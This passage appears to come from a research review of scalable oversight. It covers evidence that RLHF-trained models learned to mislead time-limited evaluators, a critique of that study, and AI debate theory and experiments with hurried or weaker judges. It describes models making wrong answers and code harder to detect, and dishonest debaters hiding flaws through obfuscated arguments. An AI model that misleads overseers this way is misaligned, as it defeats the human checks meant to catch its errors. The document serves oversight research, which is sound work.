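The evaluators kept up their effort. In the reading task they used the full three minutes with both versions of the model. In the programming task their average time rose slightly, from 540 to 558 seconds, and they wrote slightly more tests. But the programmers were already close to the ten-minute limit, so it is unclear from these times how much longer they would have needed to find the errors. Error rates rose for 71% and 76% of the reading evaluators under the two reward models, and for nine of the ten programmers, so the result was not due to a few gullible people.

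### How much of this was due to time?

Wen and colleagues kept the evaluators' time limits fixed and did not train any model on verdicts given under a time limit. The task-specific reward model learned from judges in an earlier debate study by Akbir Khan and colleagues, who had told them to do their best without time constraints. The general reward model learned from website users who set their own pace.

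The programming rule most resembles a hurried judgement because it imitates the few simple tests that evaluators wrote. But people may write only two or three tests out of habit, and might write no more if they had an hour.

Another result suggests that a short limit on the final verdict does not produce the whole effect by itself. Wen and colleagues also trained models on R*, rewarding only correct answers and programs that passed every test. Evaluators then judged 160 of the original 250 questions, presumably under the same limits. Correctness improved, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had with R^train. On the reading task, the arguments were generally unconvincing and led evaluators to say they were unsure. On the programming task, evaluators became more confident, and their confidence matched the facts better.

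Researchers could separate the two effects of time by having the same annotators judge the same outputs under a short and a long limit, then training one model on each set of verdicts. Evaluators would then judge both models' outputs under both limits. If the model trained on hurried verdicts misled evaluators even under the long limit, then training on those verdicts would have done damage that careful checking later could not undo. Comparing verdicts on the same model under the two limits would show how many more errors evaluators caught with the extra time.

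### A dispute about the reading task

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the experiment's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and argue that much of the effect may come from faults in the training. The reward models received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the story, so they could score how plausible an argument sounded but not check it against the text. The code also cut each story to a short opening before passing it to the model being trained. According to the language model GPT-4o, the remaining text was too short to answer the question in roughly 86% to 88% of cases.

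The model had little chance of raising *p* in the formula above, the share of correct answers, so it could gain mainly by making wrong answers harder to reject.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model. With the original code, reward again rose without accuracy rising. They then gave both models the full story, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, and asked it to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The original pattern therefore also depended on the model or prompt, and they did not test which.

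The original researchers replied that they had deliberately built the flaws into the reward models. They said they had withheld the story to imitate people who cannot check a long article in the time they have, and had never directly rewarded deception. They added that many developers shorten long inputs because they have limited computing power.

On this account, training the reward model without the story simulated a shortage of time. But a person with three minutes can search the story for a quotation, while a reward model without the story cannot penalise an invented one. The training therefore simulated a judge with no time to look at the text at all, a much stricter limit than the evaluators had.

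The critique greatly weakens the reading result as evidence about ordinary RLHF, but it doesn't show that corrected training would be harmless, because a model's errors can become harder to find even as it becomes more accurate. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation, so nobody knows how convincing their model's remaining wrong answers are. They also accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and say this has already happened in commercial systems trained on user feedback.

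The programming result is more reliable, though it comes from only ten evaluators. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, which is a less serious fault than the one in the reading task. It also limited program length, which may have encouraged dense code and may therefore partly explain why the programs became harder to read. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat this training.

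### How long annotators take

Annotators who compare outputs to produce training data take from a few seconds to several minutes per comparison, depending largely on the material. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) reports an average of 419 seconds (about seven minutes) for choosing between two long responses to a deliberately difficult query. In *CMI-RewardBench* (2026), a study of music generation, annotators listened to each clip for a median of 13.5 seconds. In *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (2026), a small study of paintings, people took 10.7 seconds per comparison and 27.3 seconds to rate a painting directly. Wen and colleagues say that crowdworkers often spend very little time on feedback for language models, and give one minute as an example.

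The 38,716 comparisons behind the general reward model would take about 4,500 hours at seven minutes each and about 650 hours at one minute each. Annotators may have reason to hurry even if nobody sets a limit. Casper and colleagues point out that employers often pay them per example, which rewards cutting corners.

Developers can also try to get more training data from the same reading time. In the study of long responses, annotators who also marked the passages they liked and disliked took 455 seconds, only 9% longer. A language model then rewrote the disliked passages, which produced an average of 10.4 training pairs per comparison instead of one. However, all these pairs depend on one annotator's reading of the same two responses, so an error she missed could affect several of them.

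A quick verdict and a slow one can differ for reasons other than haste. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their own comparisons of chatbot responses after three days and preferred the same response in only 68% of 75 comparisons. Researchers studying annotation time would also need to measure this ordinary inconsistency, or they could mistake it for an effect of the deadline.

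A quick verdict can mean either that the better answer was obvious or that the judge barely looked, so developers can't reliably identify hurried verdicts from response time alone. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) tried to improve a reward model by treating an annotator's faster choices as stronger preferences. They compared each person's response times only with that person's other times, because some people are quicker than others. In simulations, where faster choices tended to reflect stronger preferences, their method needed 61% to 83% as much data as the standard one.

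On a real dataset of comparisons by 227 crowd workers, response times did not help. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that the times may have been uninformative because annotators also had to rate and explain their choices. Agreement among the four people who judged each pair was a better guide. Using it raised the reward model's score on a separate test by 3 percentage points and matched the standard method's score with about 30% fewer comparisons. But if all four annotators hurry and miss the same error, this method will count their shared mistake as a strong preference.

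## Debate in theory: how little of the work a judge needs to check

In debate, a second AI system has a reason to point out an error that a hurried judge would miss, so the judge only has to check whether the error is there. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) argued that this could greatly reduce the judge's share of the work. Later theorists have worked out how much of that reduction remains when the debaters also have limits.

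### One path through the argument

Irving and colleagues give the example of someone choosing a holiday. One debater, Alice, recommends Alaska, and the other, Bob, recommends Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer, Bob wins.

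A full comparison would cover every point for and against each place, every reply to those points, and every reply to the replies. The debate follows only one line of argument, because a debater who drops the disputed point and starts a new argument loses. That line is informative because each debater chose where to attack. If Bob's case had a weaker point than the passport, Alice should have attacked that instead. Similarly, an amateur who could never evaluate a professional's moves at Go can still see from the final score who won.

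Irving and colleagues treat it as an empirical question whether lies are easier to refute than to tell, but they also give a mathematical argument that short debates could settle very large questions.

### What a limited judge could decide

For the mathematics, they replaced the human judge with a computer program that runs in *polynomial time*. This means its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or the cube. Computer scientists use this as a rough standard for a feasible computation. Without help, such a program can answer the questions in a class called P. If an AI system may give it one proposed solution to check, it can also confirm answers in the class NP. For example, filling in a giant sudoku may be very hard, but checking a completed grid is easy.

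With two debaters who take turns and play optimally, the program can settle any question in PSPACE. This class contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if the solution takes exponentially many steps. One such problem is counting the primes below a large number. Suppose Alice says how many primes there are below 2¹⁰⁰, a range of about 10³⁰ numbers, and how many of them lie in each half of the range. The two counts must add up to her total, so if the total is wrong, at least one of the counts is wrong too, and Bob says which. They then split that half in the same way, and after 100 rounds they disagree only about whether a single number is prime. The judge only has to check the additions and test that one number.

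Optimal play means that each debater always finds the best possible statement, however much computation it takes. Irving and colleagues call these results analogies and do not expect real AI systems to solve everything in PSPACE.

### Halving a dispute

The same procedure shows how much time a judge might save. Suppose an AI system has produced a calculation with 1,024 steps and a person needs ten minutes to check each one. Checking them all would take about 171 hours. Alice defends the result and Bob says it is wrong. Alice states the intermediate result after step 512. If Bob disputes that figure, he places the error in the first half, and if he accepts it, he places the error in the second. They keep halving the disputed part in the same way, and after ten rounds they agree on the figure before one particular step and disagree on the figure after it. The judge checks only that step, which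 takes ten minutes.

If Alice's result is correct, the judge will find nothing wrong with whichever step Bob leads her to. If it is wrong, the saving depends on Bob being able to tell which half holds the error, ten times in a row. Suppose there is one error and Bob picks the right half 90% of the time. The debate then reaches the faulty step only 35% of the time. To reach it 95% of the time, he has to pick the right half about 99.5% of the time in each round. If he picks the wrong half even once, the judge checks a correct step and accepts a wrong result, however careful she is.

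The steps also need definite results. Irving and colleagues point out that in a simulation with random events, a dishonest debater could pick a slightly convenient outcome at every step, so that each step looks plausible but the final result is extremely unlikely.

### Six pixels of a handwritten digit

Irving and colleagues tried a small version of the idea on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digit images. Two AI players saw the whole image and took turns revealing pixels to a judge, one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. The judge was an image classifier that saw only the revealed pixels. The researchers had trained it beforehand to recognise digits from a few random pixels of the pen stroke.

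| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy, random pixels | Debate, liar may change digit | Debate, liar commits to a digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The paper's abstract gives the figures in the last column, but the column before it is a fairer comparison with random pixels, because there the classifier chose among all ten digits and any wrong choice counted as a win for the liar. When the liar committed to a digit in advance, the classifier chose between only two. The researchers partly made up for this by letting the liar try all nine wrong digits and counting a win if any of them worked. The liar's commitment still helped the honest player a great deal, because the liar could no longer change the lie to fit the pixels already shown.

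In this experiment, the judge saw very little but was under no time pressure. The players could not lie about a pixel. They chose their moves by searching thousands of continuations with full access to the judge, so they could predict its decisions far better than a debater could predict a person's.

The researchers also played a similar game informally with people. Two debaters argued over whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog, and each could reveal one pixel. Lying proved extremely difficult. The one-pixel limit hardly mattered, because a debater who didn't reveal a pixel to refute a false claim about its colour in effect conceded the claim. The length of the conversation and the judge's ability to follow it were the real limits.

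### How much the judge has to read

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculate how much of a debate the judge must look at. In their main construction, Alice writes out every intermediate value of a computation and Bob names one place where she went wrong. The judge reads Bob's pointer, the disputed value and the two values it should follow from. For a computation with *s* elementary operations, this takes

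log₂ *s* + 3

bits, each bit being a single yes-or-no value. A computation with 1,024 operations needs 13 bits, and doubling its size adds one more.

They also prove that the judge needs to check at least log₂ *n* bits if the answer depends on all *n* bits of the question. For a question of a million bits, that is about 20. The paper presents 20 as roughly the number needed however complex the problem is, which is too optimistic because 20 is only the minimum. The number they prove to be enough grows with the number of operations in the computation, and is about 43 for a trillion operations. That is still very few, but the proof assumes that Bob has unlimited computing power and so always finds the error.

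### When neither side can find the flaw

Debates between people had already cast doubt on that assumption. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) described experiments in which people debated physics problems in front of judges who knew less physics. A dishonest debater could often build a case that both sides knew was wrong, but neither could find the flaw. The researchers called this the problem of *obfuscated arguments*.

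Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a number with 2,048 binary digits. Quick tests show that it is not prime, but they don't reveal its factors. A dishonest debater who argues that it is prime picks a number X and makes two claims, that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and that it has none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false. But if she could reliably say which, she could use the same skill to find the factors, which is far harder than showing that they exist.

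Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would fool the judge in a debate, because the two sides' arguments look so different. In the physics problems they found no such difference. The dishonest debater would pick a relevant subclaim that was about 50% likely to be true if the final answer was wrong, assert it, and argue that the answer followed from it. After several rounds, the error could be almost anywhere.

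In the 1,024-step calculation, Bob would then have to guess at every halving, and a debate would reach the faulty step one time in 1,024. The judge would have to check 512 different steps to have an even chance of finding the error, which would take her 85 hours. She can't just side with the critic, because a dishonest critic can always say that a long, correct argument contains a mistake somewhere, and a judge who samples a few steps will probably find nothing wrong whether or not the critic is right.

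Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if random checking would expose its flaws. The argument must be either short enough for the judge to check nearly all of it or robust enough that it fails only when many of its steps are wrong.

### Making the critic check everything

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, avoid the problem by having Alice write out her complete argument in steps that a person could judge. Bob predicts how a person would judge each step and names one that he thinks a person would reject. A real person then judges only that step.

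For an argument of *T* steps, an honest debater's work grows in proportion to *T* log *T*, only a little faster than the argument itself. A dishonest debater can't win even with unlimited computing power. The judge's processing grows with the length of one question and with log *T*, but the number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is. A person could therefore give feedback on a whole contract after reading a fixed number of sentences.

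That result assumes that people always give the same answer to the same question. When they don't, Alice states how likely a person is to agree with each step. Suppose she is reviewing studies on caffeine and learning. She leaves one out because of a flaw in its method and says there is a 75% chance that a person would see the flaw. If Bob objects, several people judge the study, and Alice wins if close to 75% of them agree with her.

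The number of judgements now grows with *K*², where *K* measures how strongly the final conclusion reacts to small changes in people's answers. If *K* is 1, shifting every answer's probability by one percentage point shifts the conclusion's probability by at most one point. Even then, the formulas in the published protocol give roughly 20 million judgements of the disputed step. The proof doesn't show that a handful would be enough, but the 20 million figure isn't an estimate of how many would be needed in practice, since such constants are usually chosen to keep a proof simple and the researchers' computer-checked version uses different ones.

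Bob's task is also demanding, because he has to predict human judgements accurately and check everything. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a very capable AI system might reach conclusions for which nobody could write a complete argument of manageable length that humans could check.

### Letting the critic be unsure

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) propose a different protocol, in which Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, says how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim where she thinks his estimate is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. They repeat this with the parts of that subclaim, and human judgement settles the last round. Alice scores points when Bob's estimates are wrong in the direction she named.

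Suppose Alice has hidden one flaw among ten subclaims and neither debater knows where. Bob can say that exactly one is false and give each a 90% chance of being true. If Alice says that 90% is too low for one of them, she gains 10 points nine times in ten and loses 90 points the tenth time, so on average she gains nothing. Bob's estimates still imply that her overall claim is false. The researchers prove that Bob can always find such estimates with somewhat more computing than Alice uses. The computing he needs grows at least eightfold with each subclaim added to a round, so the method is practical only when Alice splits her claims into a few parts at a time.

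An honest Alice now faces the difficulty, because Bob can cast a little doubt on each part of a correct argument, and those doubts add up if the argument needs every part. The guarantee for Alice therefore requires *stability*. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of changing. If two thirds of studies find a drug effective, overturning the claim that most do would require a quarter of the favourable studies (a sixth of all studies) to be wrong, so ρ is 4. If a conclusion fails when any one of its 1,024 steps fails, ρ is 1,024.

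If a true claim has no stable argument, Alice can lose even though she is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol can't distinguish such arguments from obfuscated ones. A dishonest Alice still loses, but only on average over many questions, which may not be enough where a single wrong answer could do serious harm. An earlier preprint defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong, and three of the current authors found and fixed the error.

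*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives simpler rules for the same class of problems, with a guarantee that holds for each question separately. Alice says which of her subclaims are true. Bob wins immediately if he can show that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors in them. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, using weights calculated from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues on it.

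Their example is a claim that holds if most of the papers in a field support it. If Alice says that 66 of 99 papers do and the claim is false, she must be wrong about at least 17 of them, so checking one of the 66 at random exposes her about a quarter of the time. If she says that only 50 do, a mistake about one paper is enough to reverse the majority, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. The rules let him reject that argument as too sensitive.

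Each round keeps the debate on a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ, so after *d* rounds the chance of exposing a lie is at least 1/ρ^*d*. With ρ = 4 and five rounds, this lower bound is one in 1,024. Catching the lie with 95% probability could then take about 3,070 debates, each ending in a human judgement, or more than 500 hours at ten minutes each. By comparison, the full argument would have over nine billion final steps if every claim had 99 subclaims.

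In the halving example, the theory doesn't reduce how much the judge has to check. Both halves of the calculation have to be right, so ρ is 2 at each of the ten splits, and the chance of reaching the error is one in 1,024. When Bob can't find the flaw, the debate helps the judge no more than checking steps at random would.

Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box that answers questions but can't be inspected. This limit applies to the combined number of questions that Bob and the judge ask. If Bob can predict human answers well, he could do most of the repetitions himself and bring the judge only a statement he expects her to reject.

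*How to Avoid Debate* (2026), by Liyan Chen, Yael Tauman Kalai and Zoe Xi, removes the opposing debater and has a single AI system prove its answer to the judge. This works if the conclusion would stay the same even if a small fraction of the human judgements were wrong, or if those judgements follow a particular algebraic pattern. People's opinions seem unlikely to follow such a pattern.

### From steps to minutes

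These proofs count steps, bits or questions, and none of them counts seconds. A rough conversion for one question is

human time = *m*(*Ra* + *b*),

where *m* is the number of debates the judge sees, *R* the number of rounds in each, *a* the time she needs to read a round, and *b* the time she needs to check the final step. In the halving example *m* is 1, *R* is 10 and *b* is ten minutes. If she spends a minute on each round, the total is 20 minutes. In theory she could skip to the end, but a person may need the earlier rounds to understand what the last step is about.

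When a judge has a time limit, the slowest step she might have to check at the end of a debate matters more than the average one. With three minutes, she can't check a ten-minute step, even if most of the others would take her one. Using smaller steps makes the debate only slightly longer, since 10,240 one-minute steps need only 14 halvings. But not every judgement divides easily into short steps. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long that ends in a simple inference full of terms the judge has never met. They also consider a judge who can follow only three statements at a time in a debate of 100. The theorem still holds for such a judge, but they suspect that people working this way would make more mistakes.

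The conversion also needs to account for how accuracy changes with time. In the earlier model of a judge gathering evidence, the judge was right 84% of the time after 100 seconds and 69% after 25. If five such judges each took 25 seconds and voted, the majority would be right about 83% of the time, using 125 seconds in total. That assumes the judges make mistakes independently, but all five may share *belief bias*, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion already seems true. Irving and colleagues cite two studies in which time pressure affected this bias and one in which it did not.

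## Debate experiments with hurried, uninformed and weaker judges

Proofs about debate assume that both debaters argue well and that the judge gets the final step right. Most experiments use a looser setup, in which two people or two models argue in ordinary prose and a judge picks a side. Whether the arguments helped has depended largely on what the judge could do without them. In two experiments from 2022, judges could briefly read the story in dispute, and the arguments made no difference. In later experiments, judges had no access to the story, and debate helped.

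### Ninety seconds with the story

Parrish and colleagues came closest to testing the deadline itself. They hired 14 experienced writers to read QuALITY stories and argue for one of two answers to each question. Half of the arguments defended the wrong answer. Writers could use up to 500 characters per argument and supported it with one to three quotations of up to 250 characters each. They earned 10 cents if a judge chose a correct answer they had defended and 50 cents if a judge chose an incorrect one, so they had good reason to make wrong answers convincing.

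The judges were 194 crowd workers. They could study the question and the two answers for as long as they liked, but once they started the clock they had 90 seconds with the story. The text then disappeared, and they had 30 more seconds to choose an answer. The judges rotated through three conditions: the story alone, the story with both sides' quotations, and the story with quotations and arguments. Clicking a quotation took the judge to its place in the story.

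| What the judge saw | Correct verdicts | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| Story | 62.5% to 70.2% | 69 seconds |
| Story and quotations | 72.3% to 74.0% | 54 seconds |
| Story, quotations and arguments | 67.7% to 71.7% | 57 seconds |

The ranges cover three groups of questions, which differ in how the researchers picked the wrong answer. Guessing would score 50%. In every group, judges did best when they saw the quotations without the arguments.

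Quotations probably help a hurried reader by showing her where to look. The judges don't seem to have spent much time reading the arguments. Two full-length arguments contain about 180 words, assuming about 5.5 characters per word, as in QuALITY's stories. Reading them at the usual pace for these stories would take between half a minute and a minute, but the median judge took only three seconds longer with the arguments than without them. If the writers used most of the space allowed, the judges must have skimmed the arguments or spent less time on the story.

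Some judges also seem to have favoured longer arguments and those with more quotations. For every ten extra words in an argument, judges were about 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose the answer it defended, compared with judges who saw only the story. Each extra quotation added 4.2 points. Arguments for right and wrong answers did not differ significantly in length, so favouring the longer one did not help judges choose correctly.

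In a follow-up survey of 91 judges, those who said they read the quotations were more accurate than those who did not, but reading the arguments made no significant difference. Almost a quarter of the judges had ignored the arguments from the start or given up on them after being misled. That is a sensible reaction to a source that is wrong half the time, but it left debate little chance to help these judges.

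### One minute or two

Before the main experiment, Parrish and colleagues tried different time limits on a smaller group of judges. Everyone had 60 seconds in the first round. Several judges complained that they could not get through the arguments, so in the second round the researchers allowed 90 seconds for half the questions. In the third round, half had 90 seconds and half had 120.

Judges' accuracy hardly changed with the time limit. They were slightly less accurate with 120 seconds than with 90, and longer limits helped most clearly when judges had only the story. The researchers concluded that a lack of reading time probably did not explain why the arguments failed to help.

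The 60-second and 120-second limits were never used in the same round, which weakens the comparison. By the third round, the judges had more practice. The writers had also seen which of their earlier arguments won, so they may have become better at defending wrong answers. These changes could have hidden an effect of the time limit.

All three limits are also very short for a story of 5,000 words. A reader at an ordinary pace gets through 3% to 7% of it in one minute and 7% to 13% in two. If the decisive passage could be anywhere in the story, the second minute only slightly raises the chance of reaching it. Parrish and colleagues acknowledge that two minutes may still have been too short, and that judges may have rushed as much as they did with one minute.

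Most judges in the main experiment finished before their time was up, and a time limit has little direct effect on people who finish early. Their pay gave them a reason to hurry. They received 15 cents per question plus 40 cents for a correct answer, so a judge with 65% accuracy earned an average of 41 cents per question. If she took a minute per question and had more waiting, spending another 30 seconds on one would cost her about 20 cents in earnings from the others. To make up for that, the extra time would have to raise her chance of being right by about 50 percentage points.

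The researchers counted a question as wrong if the judge had not chosen an answer when the final 30 seconds ran out. This rule cannot easily explain why the different time limits gave such similar results. If judges had left more questions unanswered under shorter limits, the rule would have made those limits look worse, since even a guess is right half the time.

In the main experiment, judges who took longer on average were no more accurate than quicker ones. But this compares different people, and a fast reader may do as well in 40 seconds as a slow one does in 80. It doesn't show whether the same person would have been more accurate if they had taken longer.

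### Five minutes and a rebuttal

In the single-turn study, no opponent replied to a dishonest writer's argument. Parrish and colleagues added rebuttals in their follow-up, in which new writers attacked the existing arguments. They also kept only the best 16 of 32 judges from a pilot and allowed five minutes for each verdict. The judges gave one verdict after the opening arguments and another after the rebuttals, and could consult the story both times. In the comparison condition, they saw the quotations but no arguments.

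Judges could also abstain. At first, the payments made answering worthwhile only if a judge was at least 60% sure. The researchers later raised this threshold to 75%.

| Threshold and material | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, quotations only | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| 60%, with arguments and rebuttals | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |
| 75%, quotations only | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| 75%, with arguments and rebuttals | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

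The arguments had no significant effect under either threshold. The second verdict also did not differ reliably from the first, although the judges had another five minutes and new material. With the 60% threshold and no arguments, 74.8% of answers were right both times. Some judges may not have used the extra time, and others may have been reluctant to change their first answer.

The researchers suspected that the questions explained the result. Some asked about a story's mood, for example, and both answers could be defended. A good argument for the weaker answer to such a question doesn't need a lie that an opponent could expose. Poor writing is an unlikely explanation, because the researchers rated a sample of the arguments and rebuttals above 7 out of 10 on average and found that 85% to 90% of the rebuttals clearly answered the argument they were meant to attack.

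The judges could also read part of the story themselves instead of relying on the writers. At an ordinary pace, someone could read between a third and two thirds of it in the ten minutes available for the two verdicts. A debate is less useful to a judge who can read that much.

Abstaining may be more useful to a hurried supervisor than the arguments were. With arguments, the higher threshold raised abstentions by about 15 percentage points and lowered right and wrong verdicts by about 7.5 points each. The judges therefore seem to have abstained mostly on questions where they were doing no better than chance. An organisation could send those questions to someone with more time, but it would still miss the 13% of cases in which a judge answered wrongly even though the payments discouraged guessing.

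### Judges who cannot open the story

Michael and colleagues hid the story from the judge, so the judge could not read it instead of listening to the debaters. Most of the debaters belonged to the New York University debate team. The judge had no time limit and could question the debaters after each round, but each further round carried the small penalty described earlier.

Judges were right in 84% of the 154 debates between people and 74% of the 96 consultancies (p = 0.04). Debates ended after 2.7 rounds on average, compared with 4.0 for consultancies, and were about two thirds as long. The debaters had shown the judge only 3.5% of the story by the end, so the judges did not succeed by gradually reading the source.

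A consultant, who advises the judge alone, can leave out the passage that proves her wrong. Consultants did this in 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict. Overall, dishonest human consultants deceived the judge 40% of the time. In a debate, the opponent can quote the omitted passage to the judge.

The scoring rule shows whether a session was worth the judge's time. A judge who says 50% and stops immediately scores −1. Debates between people averaged −0.89 and consultancies −1.24, so judges would have scored better by skipping the consultancies. Most of that shortfall comes from the penalty for extra rounds. The size of the penalty is arbitrary, but the example shows that an adviser can take up more of a supervisor's time than the advice is worth.

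Some judges ended debates too soon even without a deadline. In a quarter of the debates judges got wrong, they had decided after a single round, before either side could answer the other. In another 8%, they changed their minds and stopped at once, so nobody could challenge their new reasoning. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring one more round in both situations, and a typical round would take about a minute to read. They examined only the wrong verdicts, so the analysis doesn't show how often judges stopped equally early and were right.

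The researchers collected debates from February to August 2023 but introduced consultancy only in June, which weakens the comparison because the two conditions had somewhat different participants. The difference between the debate and consultancy results remained just significant (p = 0.049) after they adjusted for each judge's skill.

The quality of the debaters also mattered. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, with no detectable difference between the two. GPT-4 often repeated quotations and rarely engaged with its opponent's points. It was also bad at deceiving judges, so they did well even in consultancy.

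In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues got better results from models by making them more persuasive. For each debater's turn, a newer version of GPT-4 wrote 16 candidate arguments, and the researchers used the one that a model without access to the story found most convincing. Every debate had three rounds and a total limit of 900 words, and software marked which quotations came from the story. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with no help.

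These judges had no time limit. Khan and colleagues collected 6,476 human judgements using more than a thousand hours of annotators' time, which is roughly nine minutes or more per judgement if both figures cover the same work. Reading 900 words takes three to five minutes, so judges would have had some time to think or to question the debaters. People who read the whole story, which takes 15 to 30 minutes, scored 89% on similar questions. They would probably have scored higher on this study's questions, because it kept only those that every untimed reader had answered correctly.

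Debate therefore seems to have brought judges fairly close to the accuracy of people who read the full text, in perhaps 30% to 60% of the time those readers took. Many judges could not have finished the debate transcript within the three-minute limit that Wen and colleagues used in their study of misleading models.

Khan and colleagues tested several ways to shorten or improve the judge's work:

- Letting judges put questions to the debaters did not raise their accuracy. They could do as well by reading a finished transcript, which also saves them from waiting for replies.
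- In earlier trials with various models and set-ups, accuracy with finished transcripts stayed between 86% and 92%. One trial compared arguments of 80 to 110 words with arguments of 300 to 350 words, so cutting the reading by about two thirds did not take accuracy outside that range.
- If the researchers discarded verdicts given with less than 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained and judges were right on 94% of those. Their accuracy on the discarded questions must have been about 77%.
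- Combining six judges' verdicts, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to between 95% and 98%. At nine minutes each, that takes almost an hour, and one person could read the story in half that time or less.

Using six judges makes sense only when nobody could read the source in an hour, as with a very large codebase. The short arguments and the confidence threshold are more promising for a supervisor with little time, although people under a real deadline may be worse at recognizing when they are unsure.

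The judges made different mistakes in debate than in consultancy. In two thirds of the wrong verdicts in debates, the honest debater had chosen poor quotations, often missing one that would have settled the question. In a quarter, the judge had misread the debate or overlooked important evidence. A deadline would presumably make the judge's mistakes more common, and a stronger debater could not fully make up for evidence the judge never read.

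### What changed between the studies

| Study | Judge's access to the story | Time for a verdict | Rounds | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, single turn | Full text | 90 seconds | 1 | Text and quotations | No gain |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Full text | 5 minutes | 2 | Text and quotations | No gain |
| Michael and colleagues | Quotations | No limit, but a charge per round | 2.7 on average | Consultancy | 84% against 74% |
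| Khan and colleagues | Quotations | No limit | 3 | Consultancy | 88% against 78% |

None of the studies in the table isolates the effect of time on debate. The studies with no time limit also hid the story from judges, used more skilled debaters and compared debate with a different alternative, and any of these differences could help explain why debate worked better there than with hurried judges. To isolate the effect of time, researchers would have to give judges the same debates and the same access to the text under several deadlines, with a matching group at each deadline who saw no debate.

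Some of the differences probably matter less than others. The judge's questions made no difference in Khan and colleagues' experiment. In the two-turn study, debate did not help even with a round of rebuttals. Michael and colleagues argue that a fixed ending may matter, because debaters who know that nobody can answer their last speech have less reason to be honest in it. But Khan and colleagues fixed the number of rounds in advance and still found a gain.

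Much of the disagreement may arise because the studies compared debate with different things. The later studies used consultancy, which is easy to beat because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half of the time and faces no opposition. In the 2022 studies, judges in the comparison condition saw quotations from both sides but no arguments. Debate might have beaten consultancy in the 2022 studies too, and judges in the later studies might have done just as well with only the quotations.

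Khan and colleagues found that a language model judge was most accurate when it saw only the debaters' quotations, less accurate when it saw both quotations and arguments, and least accurate when it saw only arguments. They kept the arguments because they thought a normal exchange was more natural for people to read. The study did not test human judges on quotations alone, but in a survey during the trials, 81% of them said they relied mostly on quotations.

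That fits the result from the 90-second experiment. For questions about a text, a hurried judge might do best to read both sides' quotations first and turn to the arguments only if she is still unsure. The debaters would still be useful, because each has a reason to find passages the other would rather leave out. The method would not work for questions that no short passage can settle.

### Weaker models as judges

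A weaker judge may have all the information that an uninformed judge lacks and still not understand it. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used language models as both kinds of judge. The debaters were copies of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges ranged from Gemma 7B, a small open model, to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. They were tested on 128 questions from each of nine sets, which covered reading, mathematics, logic, science and images.

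Debate beat consultancy across all of these tasks. It compared much less favourably with a judge answering the question alone. On questions about an article that only the debaters could see, debate helped every judge except Gemma 7B. But judges, including the weakest, did even better when they could read the article themselves.

When judges had the same information as the debaters, the two mid-strength judges improved slightly or not measurably. GPT-3.5 did slightly better with debate than when answering alone (p = 0.037), while Gemini 1.0 Pro's improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.1). Gemma 7B did worse with debate, perhaps because it was too weak to follow the arguments. Gemini 1.5 Pro also did worse, but it was judging copies of itself, so it was already as capable as the debaters.

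Khan and colleagues had similar trouble outside QuALITY, when debaters based on GPT-4 argued about general exam questions before a weaker judge, Claude 2. The judge did no better with the debate than it did alone. Debate between models has therefore worked more reliably when the judge lacked information than when it lacked ability.

People may respond to debate differently from weaker AI models. According to the title of Carro and colleagues' 2026 paper, humans correct their judgements through debate but weaker AI models do not. A model's failure to benefit from debate therefore does not reliably predict whether a human reviewer would benefit.

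None of the model judges was under time pressure. The closest thing to giving them extra time was telling them to reason step by step before their verdict, which either made no significant difference or lowered accuracy. Kenton and colleagues suggest that weak judges may have preferred their own reasoning to the debaters' better reasoning.

Reducing the debate from three rounds to one had no significant effect either. Khan and colleagues found much the same with stories. Their model judges did best after one or two rounds, and the accuracy of a weaker judge, GPT-3.5, fell markedly in longer debates. If this also held for people, a hurried judge could read a third of the transcript and lose little accuracy. But the results of human judges who stopped after one round in Michael and colleagues' study give some reason to doubt this.

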